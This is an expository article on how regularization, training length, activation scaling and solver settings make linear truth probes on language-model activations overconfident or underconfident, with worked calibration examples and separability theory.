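# How regularization and probe type affect the confidence of truth probes on language models

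## What a truth probe's score is and what it means for it to be too confident

A truth probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal state as the model processes a statement and returns a score between 0 and 1 for whether the statement is true. Researchers use truth probes to find out whether language models represent truth internally, regardless of the text they produce. Two probes can classify the same statements equally accurately but give very different scores, such as 0.99 and 0.62 for the same statement. Much of that difference comes from the type of classifier the researcher chose, how strongly they penalized large weights, and when they stopped training.

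### From a sentence to a labelled activation

A language model splits text into tokens (words, pieces of words, and punctuation marks) and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each list then passes through a long series of computations called layers (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*). At every layer, the model first moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, then runs each token's list through a small neural network. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. Its length, d, is in the thousands in the models that researchers usually probe. The probe receives only this activation, not the sentence.

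To train a truth probe, researchers need statements they already know to be true or false. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, wrote theirs from templates: "The city of [city] is in [country]", "x is larger than y", translations of Spanish words, and negated versions of some of these. They ran each statement through a LLaMA-2 model and saved a single activation.

Marks and Tegmark chose which activation to save by experiment. They ran the model on a prompt ending in a true statement (Toronto is in Canada) and stored all its activations. Then they ran it on the same prompt with "Chicago" in place of "Toronto" and swapped in the stored activations one at a time. Some swaps moved the model's output from FALSE towards TRUE, and one group of these was at the end of the statement and the punctuation after it. So for the 13-billion-parameter model they used the activation at the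 closing punctuation mark, at layer 15.

The result is a table with one row per statement. Each row contains d numbers and a label y, which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The labels come from atlases and dictionaries, not from the model. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object that these labels can differ from what the model has learned. For example, "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is labeled 0 because it is false, even if Bissau never appeared in the model's training data. Since every label is 0 or 1, a probe that later returns an intermediate score, such as 0.7, did not learn it from intermediate labels.

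A correctness probe computes its score in the same way as a truth probe, but its training labels record whether the model's own answer to a question was right. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) uses a typical one, a logistic regression with an L2 penalty, fitted on 10,000 trivia questions, that reads the activation at the last token before the answer. Other probes read the activation earlier or later, and *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares probes from before and after the model has produced its solution. Marks and Tegmark distinguish correctness from truth, and by their definition "What country is Paris in? France" has no truth value. The difference matters for evidence about confidence because a correctness label depends on how good the model is. The same question can be labeled 1 for one model and 0 for another, while a truth label doesn't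 depend on the model.

### From an activation to a score

A linear probe has one weight for each of the d numbers in the activation x, collected in a vector w, and one further number b, the intercept. It multiplies each entry of x by its weight and adds everything up:

z = w·x + b

The sum z is the logit, and it can be any number, positive or negative. The sigmoid function squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

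score = σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a probe usually classifies a statement as true when its score is above that. For example, if activations had only two entries, with w = (2, −1), b = 0 and x = (1, 0.5), the logit would be 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and the score would be 0.82. Logistic regression, mass-mean probes and linear discriminant analysis all use this formula but compute w differently. A small neural network replaces the weighted sum with a more flexible function.

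### Direction and length

Any weight vector is a direction times a length. Write u for the vector of length 1 that points the same way as w, and ‖w‖ for the length of w. Then

z = ‖w‖ (u·x) + b

The quantity u·x measures how far the activation lies along the probe's direction, and it alone determines how the probe ranks statements. The length of the probe's weight vector scales all the logits together, so it affects the sharpness of the scores, meaning how close they are to 0 or 1, but not the ranking.

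If every weight in the probe above is made three times larger, its logit rises from 1.5 to 4.5 and its score from 0.82 to 0.989. If every weight is instead cut to a third, the logit falls to 0.5 and the score to 0.62. Tripling the weights cubes the odds in favour of "true", from about 4.5 to 1 to about 90 to 1, and cutting them to a third takes the cube root, about 1.6 to 1. Positive logits stay positive and negative ones negative, so all three probes classify every statement the same way at the 0.5 threshold and have the same accuracy. They also have the same AUROC, which is the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one.

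Accuracy stays fixed in this example because the intercept b is zero, as it is in the probes of Marks and Tegmark, who first subtract the mean from their activations. If b is not zero, stretching w alone moves the point along u at which the score crosses 0.5, which changes some classifications but not the ranking. Temperature scaling avoids this by dividing the whole logit, including the intercept, by one number. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that this does not change accuracy. The offset can also shift when the probe is unchanged. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trained a truth probe on plain text and applied it to text in a chat format. The direction still separated true from false, but the offset had shifted, so the paper reported differences between scores instead of the scores themselves.

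The length of the weight vector w also means little without the scale of the activations, because doubling every activation and halving every weight leaves every score unchanged. The relevant quantity is how widely w·x spreads over the statements. Li and Sur (2025), in *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification*, therefore divide the logit by that spread before they work out what the score should be.

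This is a problem for researchers who want to read the score as the model's degree of belief. Herrmann and Levinstein set out conditions under which something inside a language model could count as a belief, including one that comes in degrees. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, use calibrated probe scores as belief probabilities, though they call them estimates of support rather than direct observations of a credence. Suppose a raw probe returns 0.82 for some statement. Training with a different penalty might have produced the same direction but a weight vector three times as long, and the score would have been 0.989. The language model and its activations are the same in both cases. There may be a good argument for preferring one score, but it has to rest on something other than the probe's output.

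### Calibration

One outside standard for a probe's scores is calibration, which means that the scores match how often the statements turn out to be true. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example that of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right. A sigmoid guarantees only that a score is between 0 and 1, not that it is calibrated. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad make this criticism of probes that simply apply a sigmoid to the distance from a dividing plane.

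A probe is overconfident where its scores are further from 0.5 than the fraction of statements with those scores that are true. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, give the example of a classifier that predicts 0.9 where the true rate is 0.8. Below 0.5, overconfident scores are too low, such as a score of 0.1 where 20% of the statements are true. A probe is underconfident where its scores are too close to 0.5, such as 0.7 where the rate is 0.8, or 0.3 where it is 0.2.

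Here is an invented test set of 1,000 statements, in four groups of 250. The original probe assigns logits of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 to the groups. The other columns show the scores after scaling the probe's weights up or down, and the intercept is zero throughout.

| Original logit | Share true | Weights ×3 | Original weights | Weights ×1/3 | Weights ×1/7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 0.18 | 0.011 | 0.182 | 0.378 | 0.447 |
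| −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.182 | 0.378 | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.818 | 0.622 | 0.542 | 0.518 |
| 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.989 | 0.818 | 0.622 | 0.553 |
| ECE | | 0.183 | 0.002 | 0.138 | 0.184 |
| Brier score | | 0.225 | 0.192 | 0.214 | 0.232 |

All four probes have an accuracy of 72% and an AUROC of 0.77, but only the original is calibrated. In every row, the probe with tripled weights is overconfident and the two with shortened weights are underconfident.

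The ECE row gives the expected calibration error, the most common summary of such a table. One sorts the scores into bins, takes the gap between the average score and the observed frequency in each bin, drops the sign, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the statements:

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) · |frequency_m − average score_m|

where n_m is the number of statements in bin m and n the total. (Guo and colleagues bin by the confidence in whichever class the classifier favours, which comes to the same thing in this example.)

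The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the probe's score and the 0/1 label, so lower is better, and a probe that always outputs 0.5 gets 0.25. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun et al., 2026) gives the standard decomposition of the Brier score into calibration error and the uncertainty left when one knows only the probe's score. ECE measures only the first part. In the table, the second part is 0.192 in every column because the four probes sort the statements into the same groups. Anything above 0.192 is calibration error caused by the probe vector having the wrong length. A probe with a better direction would lower the 0.192.

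In real data too, two sets of scores can rank answers about equally well but differ in calibration. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares a correctness probe with the confidence that the same model states in words. The two have almost the same AUROC, 0.756 and 0.758, but the probe's ECE is 0.044 and that of the stated confidence is 0.093. AUROC alone therefore doesn't show whether a probe's scores are well calibrated.

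### Which way a probe errs

The probe with tripled weights is overconfident and the one with weights a seventh as long is underconfident, yet their ECEs are almost equal, at 0.183 and 0.184. For the last group, where the right number is 0.82, the first probe gives 0.989 and the second gives 0.553. ECE doesn't show the direction of the error because its formula takes an absolute value, as *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) points out. The Brier score doesn't show it either, because squaring also removes the sign. So a paper that reports only that a stronger penalty lowered ECE has not shown whether the earlier probe was overconfident. It probably was, since a stronger penalty shortens the weights, but the reliability table is needed to check.

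*Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023) keeps the sign of the calibration error by removing the absolute value from ECE, so a negative result means mostly overconfident predictions and a positive one mostly underconfident predictions. (Bai and colleagues subtract the other way round, so for them positive means overconfident.) Errors in opposite directions can then cancel, though this hardly mattered in *Beyond Deep Ensembles* because most of the models erred in one direction almost throughout. With a truth probe, one must first convert each raw score into confidence in the favoured answer, so that 0.011 for "true" becomes 0.989 for "false". Otherwise the gaps can cancel even when the probe is overconfident everywhere. In the column for tripled weights, for example, subtracting the share true from the raw score gives gaps of −0.169, −0.198, +0.198 and +0.169, which sum to zero. Berta and colleagues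 avoid cancellation by splitting the calibration error into an overconfident part and an underconfident part, which add up to the total.

Small differences in ECE are somewhat unreliable. Chance variation within bins raises the estimate, so even a perfectly calibrated probe gets an ECE above zero on a finite test set. Berta and colleagues ran binary tests where the true error was known, and most estimators fitted on the same points they were scoring overestimated it in 69 to 98% of trials. Wide bins can instead lower the estimate by averaging overconfident and underconfident scores together.

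It remains to ask what length would be the right one, and the answer depends on the direction. Bai and colleagues study an idealized case in which activations follow a standard Gaussian distribution and a true weight vector w* generates the labels, each statement being true with probability σ(w*·x). Let θ be the angle between the fitted vector w and w*. Among statements with score p, the share that are true is then

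E[ σ( (‖w*‖/‖w‖) · cos θ · logit(p) + ‖w*‖ · sin θ · Z ) ]

where logit(p) is the logit that produces the score p, Z is a standard Gaussian random number and E averages over it. If the direction is perfect, θ is zero and only the ratio of lengths is left. Weights three times too long then turn a true 0.82 into a reported 0.989, as in the table. But suppose that the length is exactly right, with both vectors of length 1, and the direction is off by 60 degrees. Of the statements that score 0.82, only about 66% are true. To be calibrated, this probe would need weights a little under half as long as the true ones. Li and Sur build their correction on the same relation: the worse the alignment, the softer the scores have to be.

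## Proof that separable activations drive unpenalized logistic regression to extreme probabilities

Logistic regression sets both the direction and the length of the weight vector w by minimizing the logistic loss. If some hyperplane separates the true training statements from the false ones without error, a longer w can always lower the loss, so no length is best. The scores then depend on where the fitting program stops.

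### The loss has no minimum on separable data

Write s = +1 for a true statement and s = −1 for a false one. The quantity s(w·x) is then the logit in favour of the correct label, and it is positive when the probe classifies the statement correctly. (The intercept b needs no separate treatment, because one can add a constant entry of 1 to every activation and count b as its weight.) The loss on one statement is minus the logarithm of the score that the probe gives to the correct label, and the training loss is the average over all n statements:

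L(w) = (1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−s_i w·x_i))

If the data are separable, there is at least one w for which s_i w·x_i is positive for every i. Multiplying such a w by some c greater than 1 makes every logit in favour of the correct label c times larger, which shrinks every exponential and so lowers every term of the sum. The loss tends to 0 as c grows without limit, but it is positive at every finite w because each term is the logarithm of a number greater than 1. So no finite w minimizes the loss, since a long enough separating vector always has a lower one. *Condition Number Analysis of Logistic Regression* (Freund, Grigas and Mazumder, 2018) gives essentially this argument.

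In the earlier example, tripling the weights raised a score from 0.82 to 0.989, and multiplying the original weights by ten would raise it to 0.9999997. On separable data, scaling up weights that already classify every training example correctly still lowers the training loss.

The converse is nearly true. A finite minimizing w, which statisticians call the maximum likelihood estimate, exists if and only if the data overlap, meaning that every nonzero w puts at least one statement strictly on the wrong side. Albert and Anderson showed this in 1984, and *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) summarizes the result. In the borderline case between separation and overlap, some hyperplane puts no points on the wrong side but passes through some of them. For example, put a true statement at +1, a false one at −1, and one of each at 0. The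 two at 0 keep a score of 0.5 whatever the weight is, but the loss on the other two still falls with every increase in the weight, so again there is no finite minimum.

When the data do overlap, the amount of overlap limits the length of w. Freund and colleagues find the unit-length direction that minimizes the average distance by which statements fall on the wrong side, counting correctly classified statements as zero. Call this minimum m. The loss at any w is at least m‖w‖, and the loss at w = 0 is log 2, or about 0.69, so the best w can be no longer than 0.69/m. This limit is about 7 when m = 0.1 and about 69 when m = 0.01. So when the data barely overlap, an optimal w exists but can be very long.

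### Why a hyperplane can usually divide the activations

A truth dataset often has fewer statements than an activation has entries. Suppose n is at most d and the activations are in general position, meaning that any d or fewer of them are linearly independent. Then the n equations w·x_i = s_i in d unknowns always have a solution, which gives every statement a logit of exactly 1 in favour of its label. This holds for any labelling, whether the labels record truth, whether the sentence has an even number of letters, or the results of coin flips.

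Many models with 7 or 8 billion parameters have activations with 4,096 dimensions. Template datasets like those of Marks and Tegmark mostly contain a few hundred to a few thousand statements, so a hyperplane can usually separate them under any labelling. The main exception is when two identical activations have opposite labels. Real activations may also lie close to a subspace of far fewer dimensions. If they don't lie exactly in it, a separating hyperplane still exists, but it may need very large weights, and a fitting program may stop before it finds them.

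What happens when n is larger than d? Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted the labellings of n points that a hyperplane through the origin can separate. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short derivation. Call the count C(n, d) and add one more point. Each separable labelling of the old points extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways if some separating hyperplane can pass through the new point, because a tiny tilt then puts the point on either side. Forcing the hyperplane through a fixed point uses up one dimension, so there are C(n, d−1) labellings of this kind. Hence

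C(n+1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d−1)

and, starting from a single point, which has two labellings,

C(n, d) = 2 Σ_{i=0}^{d−1} (n−1 choose i)

Dividing the number of separable labellings by the total, 2ⁿ, gives the chance that a random labelling is separable. This equals the chance of getting fewer than d heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin, which is one half at n = 2d by symmetry. For example, with d = 2 and four points, 8 of the 16 labellings are separable.

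For large d, the probability that a random labelling is separable drops sharply as the number of statements passes 2d. At d = 4,096, this probability is 0.98 for 8,000 statements, 0.5 for 8,192, 0.01 for 8,400, and practically zero for 10,000.

Truth labels are not coin flips, though, and if the activations carry information about them, separation becomes easier. Candès and Sur worked out how much easier for Gaussian activations whose labels follow a logistic model, so that each statement is true with probability σ(b* + w*·x). In the limit of large n and d, the data are almost surely separable if d/n is above a threshold and almost surely overlap if it is below. For balanced classes the threshold is

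h(γ) = min over t of E[ max(tV − Z, 0)² ]

Here γ is the standard deviation of the true logit w*·x, and Z is a standard Gaussian. V is the product of a second standard Gaussian X and a label that is +1 with probability σ(γX) and −1 otherwise. When γ = 0, the labels carry no signal and the formula gives Cover's threshold of one half. The threshold falls towards zero as γ grows, so a stronger signal makes larger datasets separable. Class imbalance also lowers the threshold.

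The table applies the threshold to d = 4,096. Candès and Sur give the values in the first and last rows, and the middle two come from evaluating their formula numerically. "Best possible accuracy" is the accuracy of a classifier that knows the true w* and b*.

| Labels | Best possible accuracy | Threshold for d/n | Separable up to about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 50% | 0.500 | 8,200 statements |
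| Balanced, γ = 2 | 78% | 0.345 | 11,900 statements |
| Balanced, γ = 5 | 89% | 0.185 | 22,000 statements |
| Coin with 90% heads | 90% | 0.255 | 16,100 statements |

The second row matters most for confidence. In that row, even the true weights misclassify 22% of statements, yet with 10,000 training statements some hyperplane almost certainly classifies every one correctly, using the thousands of other directions to fit the statements those weights get wrong. The last row is relevant to correctness probes. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, a probe can separate its right answers from its wrong ones on a training set of 10,000, the size used in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, even if the activations contain no information about which answers are right.

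In simulations with 4,000 data points, Candès and Sur found that the formula accurately predicted where the data changed from overlapping to separable. For the 90% coin, every dataset overlapped when d/n was below 0.24, and every dataset was separable when it was above 0.28. Correlations between the entries of the activations make no difference, because multiplying all activations by an invertible matrix doesn't affect whether a hyperplane can divide them. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the result from Gaussian data to elliptical distributions. Real activations may not follow an elliptical distribution either, so the sizes in the table are rough guides.

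Perfect training accuracy alone is therefore no evidence that a language model represents truth. A probe with 4,096 weights could do equally well on 4,000 statements with random labels. Cover also studied when separating the training points determines the label of a new point. He called a new point ambiguous if two hyperplanes that both separate the training points can put it on opposite sides. When the number of training points n is at most the number of weights d, every new point in general position is ambiguous. Even at n = 8,192 and d = 4,096, his count implies that about 98% of the separable labellings leave a given new point ambiguous. Evidence about truth has to come from statements that the probe did not train on.

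### What gradient descent does when there is no minimum

Since many hyperplanes separate the training data and all of them allow a loss arbitrarily close to zero, the fitting procedure determines which one the probe ends up with. Gradient descent starts from some w, often zero, and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that after t steps

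w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

The vector ŵ is the shortest one that gives every training statement a logit of at least 1 in favour of its label. It points in the maximum-margin direction, whose dividing hyperplane is furthest from the nearest training points. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets and otherwise grows no faster than log log t. The length of w therefore grows like log t, and its direction converges to that of ŵ.

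In the gradient, each statement's activation is multiplied by one minus the probe's score for the correct label, which is about exp(−z) when that label has a large logit z. A statement with a logit of 10 has a multiplier about 150 times smaller than one with a logit of 5. As w grows, the statements nearest the hyperplane supply almost all of the gradient and turn w towards the maximum-margin direction. The gradient also shrinks exponentially as w gets longer, so the length of w grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. At step t the nearest statements have logits of about log t, so the probe gives their wrong labels a probability proportional to 1/t.

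After t training steps, the loss is roughly proportional to 1/t, but the error in the probe's direction is roughly proportional to 1/log t, so the error at step 100 does not halve until about step 10,000. Two unpenalized probes with the same training accuracy and almost no training loss may therefore still point in noticeably different directions.

The limiting direction does not depend on the starting point. Wu, Braverman and Lee (2023), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, proved that it is also the same for any constant step size, even one so large that the loss rises and falls during training. Ji, Dudík and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses*, showed that shrinking an L2 penalty to zero leads to the same direction. The direction does depend on the optimizer. In an example by Soudry and colleagues, Adam,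 which adapts the step size separately for each weight, separated the data perfectly but did not approach the maximum-margin direction.

The logarithmic pace is likewise specific to constant step sizes. *Gradient Descent Converges Linearly for Logistic Regression on Separable Data* (Axiotis and Sviridenko, 2023) shows that the loss falls exponentially when the step size grows in proportion to the inverse of the loss. The logits then grow roughly in proportion to the number of steps instead of its logarithm. One therefore can't infer much about a probe's sharpness from the number of training steps without also knowing the optimizer and step size.

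### Two points worked out exactly

The smallest separable dataset has one true statement at x = +1 and one false statement at x = −1. Let the probe have a single weight w and no intercept. Both statements then have a logit of w in favour of their labels, and the loss is log(1 + exp(−w)). Gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, changes w at the rate

dw/dt = 1/(1 + exp(w))

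Multiplying both sides by 1 + exp(w) and integrating from w = 0 at t = 0 gives

w + exp(w) = 1 + t

| Training time t | Weight w | Score at +1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.609 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 0.898 |
| 100 | 4.57 | 0.990 |
| 1,000 | 6.90 | 0.9990 |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 0.9999 |

For large t, w is almost exactly log t, as the theorem of Soudry and colleagues predicts. The probe classifies both statements correctly for every t > 0, so further training only makes its probabilities more extreme. Between t = 10 and t = 10,000, the odds in favour of "true" at +1 rise from about 9:1 to about 10,000:1 without any new data.

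### When extreme scores are overconfident

Scores this extreme are not always overconfident. If every statement at +1 in the population is true and every one at −1 is false, the probe at t = 10,000 is still slightly underconfident, and training longer improves its calibration. Bai and colleagues likewise call nearly all-or-nothing scores overconfident only when the activation leaves real uncertainty about the label.

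Now suppose the classes overlap in the population, with 10% of the statements at +1 false and 10% of those at −1 true. The correct scores are 0.9 at +1 and 0.1 at −1. A researcher who collects five statements at each point has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of seeing no exceptions, in which case the training data are separable and the scores approach 0 and 1. If instead exactly one of the ten statements is an exception and the probe has no intercept, the optimum is finite, with w = log 9 ≈ 2.2 and a score of 0.9 at +1.

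A few more statements would soon make one-dimensional activations inseparable, but activations with 4,096 dimensions often stay separable, because a hyperplane can use the other entries to correctly classify statements that one entry alone would get wrong. In the γ = 2 row of the table, the training data are separable even though the best possible classifier gets 22% of new statements wrong. Unpenalized training still pushes the scores towards 0 and 1, so they are bound to be overconfident on new statements.

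Log loss, the training loss computed on new statements, is large when a probe is confidently wrong. A score of 0.9999 for a false statement gives a loss of −log(0.0001) = 9.2, while a probe that always answers 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 on every statement. In the population with 10% exceptions, the average log loss is 0.33 for the calibrated probe, 0.47 for the probe at t = 100, and 0.92 for the probe at t = 10,000. The last probe is right 90% of the time but still has a higher loss than a constant 0.5. The Brier score rises much less, from 0.090 for the calibrated probe to 0.100 at t = 10,000, because no single squared error can exceed 1.

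Soudry and colleagues proved in general that if the maximum-margin direction misclassifies even one validation example, the validation loss eventually grows like log t, although the error rate may keep falling. They observed this pattern in a neural network image classifier trained without a penalty. Between epochs 50 and 4,000 (passes through the training data), its validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9% while its validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18. The length of its last layer's weights doubled over the same period.

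They recommend using validation error instead of validation loss to decide how long to train. That is sensible for someone who needs only the classifications, but the rising loss matters if the scores will be read as probabilities, and it is one argument for early stopping.

Unpenalized probes can also be overconfident when the classes overlap in the training data, and separable data are the extreme case of this bias. Bai and colleagues studied unpenalized logistic regression where the logistic model is correct and the number of examples n is much larger than the dimension d, so that a finite optimum exists. They proved that its scores are overconfident at every level above 0.5, by an amount roughly proportional to d/n, and by symmetry the same holds below 0.5. Their simulation with 2,000 examples and 100 dimensions shows the effect clearly.

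### What the software returns

A fitting program has to return some finite w even when no optimum exists. SAS's manual page *The LOGISTIC Procedure* describes the solution as sometimes "at infinity". Iterative solvers generally stop when the gradient or the improvement in the loss drops below a set tolerance, or when they reach a maximum number of iterations. On separable data, the gradient becomes small because the loss flattens as w grows, so a solver can report convergence even though the loss has no minimum.

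In the two-point example, the size of the gradient is 1/(1 + exp(w)), which equals one minus the score at +1. A solver that stops when the gradient reaches a tolerance of 0.01 therefore gives a score of 0.99. With a tolerance of 0.0001, the default in the Python library scikit-learn, the score would be 0.9999, and with a tolerance of 0.000001 it would be 0.999999. Scikit-learn also applies an L2 penalty by default, which the user would have to turn off. The final score also depends on the scale of the activations. If both activations were ten times larger, the gradient would be ten times larger at the same score, so a tolerance of 0.01 would give a score of 0.999.

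If the iteration limit stops the solver first, the result depends on the algorithm. After five steps of size 1 from w = 0, gradient descent gives a score of 0.83 at +1. Newton's method, which also uses the curvature of the loss, gives 0.998 after five steps, because each step adds more than 1 to the weight even when the loss is nearly flat.

Perfect training accuracy proves that the data are separable. The data may also be separable when accuracy is lower, since the solver may have stopped before it found a separating hyperplane. Candès and Sur test for separability in their simulations with a linear program. It searches for weights between −1 and 1 that put no statement on the wrong side of the hyperplane and maximize the sum of the logits in favour of the correct labels. If that sum is above zero, unpenalized logistic regression has no finite optimum on the data, and the scores it returns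 depend on the solver's settings.

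## Theory of the L2 penalty: from overconfident to underconfident scores

An L2 penalty adds (λ/2)‖w‖² to the training loss, so a longer weight vector increases the penalty even when it reduces the original loss. The penalized loss therefore has a minimum at a finite weight length even on separable data, where the original loss has no minimum. That length can still be too great or too small for the scores to be calibrated.

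### A penalty gives the weights a finite length

With the penalty, the quantity to minimize is

J(w) = (1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−s_i w·x_i)) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

At w = 0, J equals log 2. The first term is never negative, so any w with (λ/2)‖w‖² above log 2 does worse than w = 0. The best w therefore has length at most √(2 log 2/λ), about 1.18/√λ. Because J is continuous and curves upwards in every direction, it has exactly one minimum within that limit. Most programs leave the intercept b unpenalized. The minimum is still at a finite b if the training data contain both true and false statements, because a very large positive or negative b would misclassify one of the two classes, and the loss on that class would grow with the size of b.

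Take again the true statement at +1 and the false one at −1, with a single weight w and no intercept. Setting the derivative of J to zero gives

λw = 1/(1 + exp(w))

The right-hand side is one minus the score at +1. It falls as w grows, while the left-hand side rises from zero, so the two sides are equal at exactly one value of w. The last column of the table assumes that 10% of the statements at +1 in the population are false, as in the earlier example, so the correct score is 0.9.

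| λ | Weight w | Score at +1 | If the correct score is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | underconfident by 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 1.63 | 0.84 | underconfident by 0.06 |
| 0.01 | 3.36 | 0.966 | overconfident by 0.07 |
| 0.001 | 5.25 | 0.995 | overconfident by 0.09 |

For small λ, the weight grows roughly like log(1/λ), so λ has to change by a large factor to change the logit much. A score of 0.9 requires λ = 0.046. If 30% of the statements at +1 were false, the correct score would be 0.7, which requires λ = 0.35. A training set that happens to contain no exceptions could come from either population, so choosing the right penalty requires labelled statements from outside the training set.

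If one training statement in ten is an exception, the condition for the minimum becomes

σ(w) = 0.9 − λw

Without a penalty, the probe's score is 0.9, which is correct, so any penalty makes the probe underconfident. At λ = 0.1, the score falls to 0.78. A probe with a weak penalty is therefore not always overconfident, although it usually is when it has thousands of weights.

With more than one dimension, the penalty also affects the direction of w. The general condition for the minimum is

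λw = (1/n) Σ (1 − q_i) s_i x_i

where q_i is the score that the probe gives to the correct label of statement i. Under a very strong penalty, w is close to zero and every q_i is close to 0.5. For balanced classes the sum then reduces to

w ≈ (mean true activation − mean false activation) / (4λ)

As λ grows, the probe's direction approaches that of a mass-mean probe. As λ shrinks to zero on separable data, the direction approaches the maximum-margin direction. Changing λ may therefore change how the probe ranks statements as well as how close its scores are to 0 or 1.

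### Why the value of C or λ means little alone

Many researchers fit probes with scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression*, whose parameter C is the inverse of the penalty strength and has a default of 1. The program minimizes

½‖w‖² + C Σ log(1 + exp(−s_i w·x_i))

Dividing by C n does not move the minimum, and it turns the sum into an average. The first term becomes ‖w‖²/(2C n), so λ = 1/(C n).

At the default C = 1, λ is 0.01 for 100 statements and 0.0001 for 10,000. Increasing the number of copies of each of the two points from 50 to 5,000 raises the score at +1 from 0.966 to 0.9993, although C and the share of true statements at each point stay the same.

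This behaviour makes sense when the statements are independent, because the term ‖w‖²/(2C) is, up to a constant, minus the logarithm of a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance C for each weight, and a prior should matter less as evidence accumulates. But statements written from templates are often near-copies of each other. A researcher who adds nine rewordings of every statement cuts λ to a tenth of its value and so makes the scores more extreme, even if the rewordings contain almost no new evidence about truth.

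The documentation for the development version of scikit-learn lists a parameter alpha that multiplies the penalty, so lowering alpha weakens the penalty, whereas lowering C strengthens it.

The scale of the activations has an even larger effect. Suppose one multiplies every activation by a. The logit of statement i is then w·(a x_i), which equals v·x_i for v = a w. Written in terms of v, the penalty is

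(λ/2)‖w‖² = (λ/(2a²))‖v‖²

Multiplying the activations by a has the same effect on the logits as dividing λ by a². At λ = 1, the two-point probe gives 0.60. If the points were at +10 and −10, it would give 0.966, the same value as in the table at λ = 0.01.

Researchers either use activations as the model produces them, standardize each entry to mean 0 and variance 1, or divide each activation by its length. For activations with d = 4,096 entries, the squared length averages 4,096 after standardization and is exactly 1 after division by length. If scale were the only difference, C = 1 on standardized activations would have the same effect as C = 4,096 on unit-length activations.

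The next table shows how this could affect the scores. It assumes 1,000 statements, C = 1 and d = 4,096. It also assumes that true and false statements lie at opposite points along one direction, that this direction accounts for 1% of the activation's squared length, and that the probe uses only this direction. The two scales for raw activations are invented.

| Activations | Average squared length | Score for a true statement |
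|---|---|---|
| Unit length | 1 | 0.84 |
| Raw, entries with standard deviation 0.1 | 41 | 0.989 |
| Standardized | 4,096 | 0.9998 |
| Raw, entries with standard deviation 3 | 36,864 | 0.99997 |

All four probes separate the statements perfectly. If activations get longer from one layer to the next, fitting a probe at every layer with the same C weakens the penalty at later layers. Sharper scores at those layers would then be no evidence that the model had become more certain.

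Standardizing the activations can also change the probe's direction. An entry that varies little in the raw activations needs a large weight to have much effect on the score, and the L2 penalty shrinks large weights. After standardization, a much smaller weight has the same effect. To reproduce a probe's confidence, researchers need to know C, the number of training statements and how the activations were scaled.

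### Overconfidence when the model is correct

The two-point example is too simple to show the bias that Bai and colleagues proved for many dimensions, where unpenalized scores are overconfident by an amount roughly proportional to d/n even if the logistic model is correct. Subtracting their formula for the share of true statements from the score p gives the calibration error:

Δ_p = p − E[ σ( (‖w*‖/‖w‖) · cos θ · logit(p) + ‖w*‖ · sin θ · Z ) ]

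As before, θ is the angle between w and the true vector w*, and a positive Δ_p means overconfidence when p is above 0.5.

In this formula, a probe can be overconfident because w is too long or because it points in the wrong direction. If w is longer than w*, the ratio of lengths is below 1, so the true log-odds of a statement are closer to zero than the probe's logit. Misalignment shrinks the log-odds further, through cos θ, and adds the term with Z, which is the part of the true logit that depends on directions the probe ignores. For positive logits, the sigmoid flattens as it rises, so averaging over this term pulls the share of true statements down towards 0.5.

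Both errors come largely from random estimation error. The fitted vector consists of a component along w* and a random error spread over the other d − 1 directions, which makes the vector longer and turns it away from w*. In the expansion by Bai and colleagues for small d/n, the squared length of this random error is about 4.8 d/n when ‖w*‖ = 1.

With 2,000 examples and 100 dimensions, the random error therefore has a length of about 0.49. The component along w* is about 5% too long. Together, these give the fitted vector a length of about 1.16 and a direction about 25 degrees away from w*. About 70% of the statements that score 0.75 are true. With only the excess length or only the wrong direction, about 72% would be.

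Their simulations with 100 dimensions covered values of d/n from 0.01 to 0.25. Logistic regression was overconfident at every value, and more so at higher ones. A five-class version trained on 25,000 real images, each with 3,072 pixel values, was also overconfident. This test did not use Gaussian inputs or artificial labels, though its inputs were pixels rather than language model activations.

Textbook theory predicts no such bias. If d stays fixed while n grows, the calibration error at a given score is about equally likely to be positive or negative. The bias appears when d is a fixed fraction of n, which is closer to how probes are trained. A probe with 4,096 dimensions would need about 82,000 statements to bring d/n down to even 0.05.

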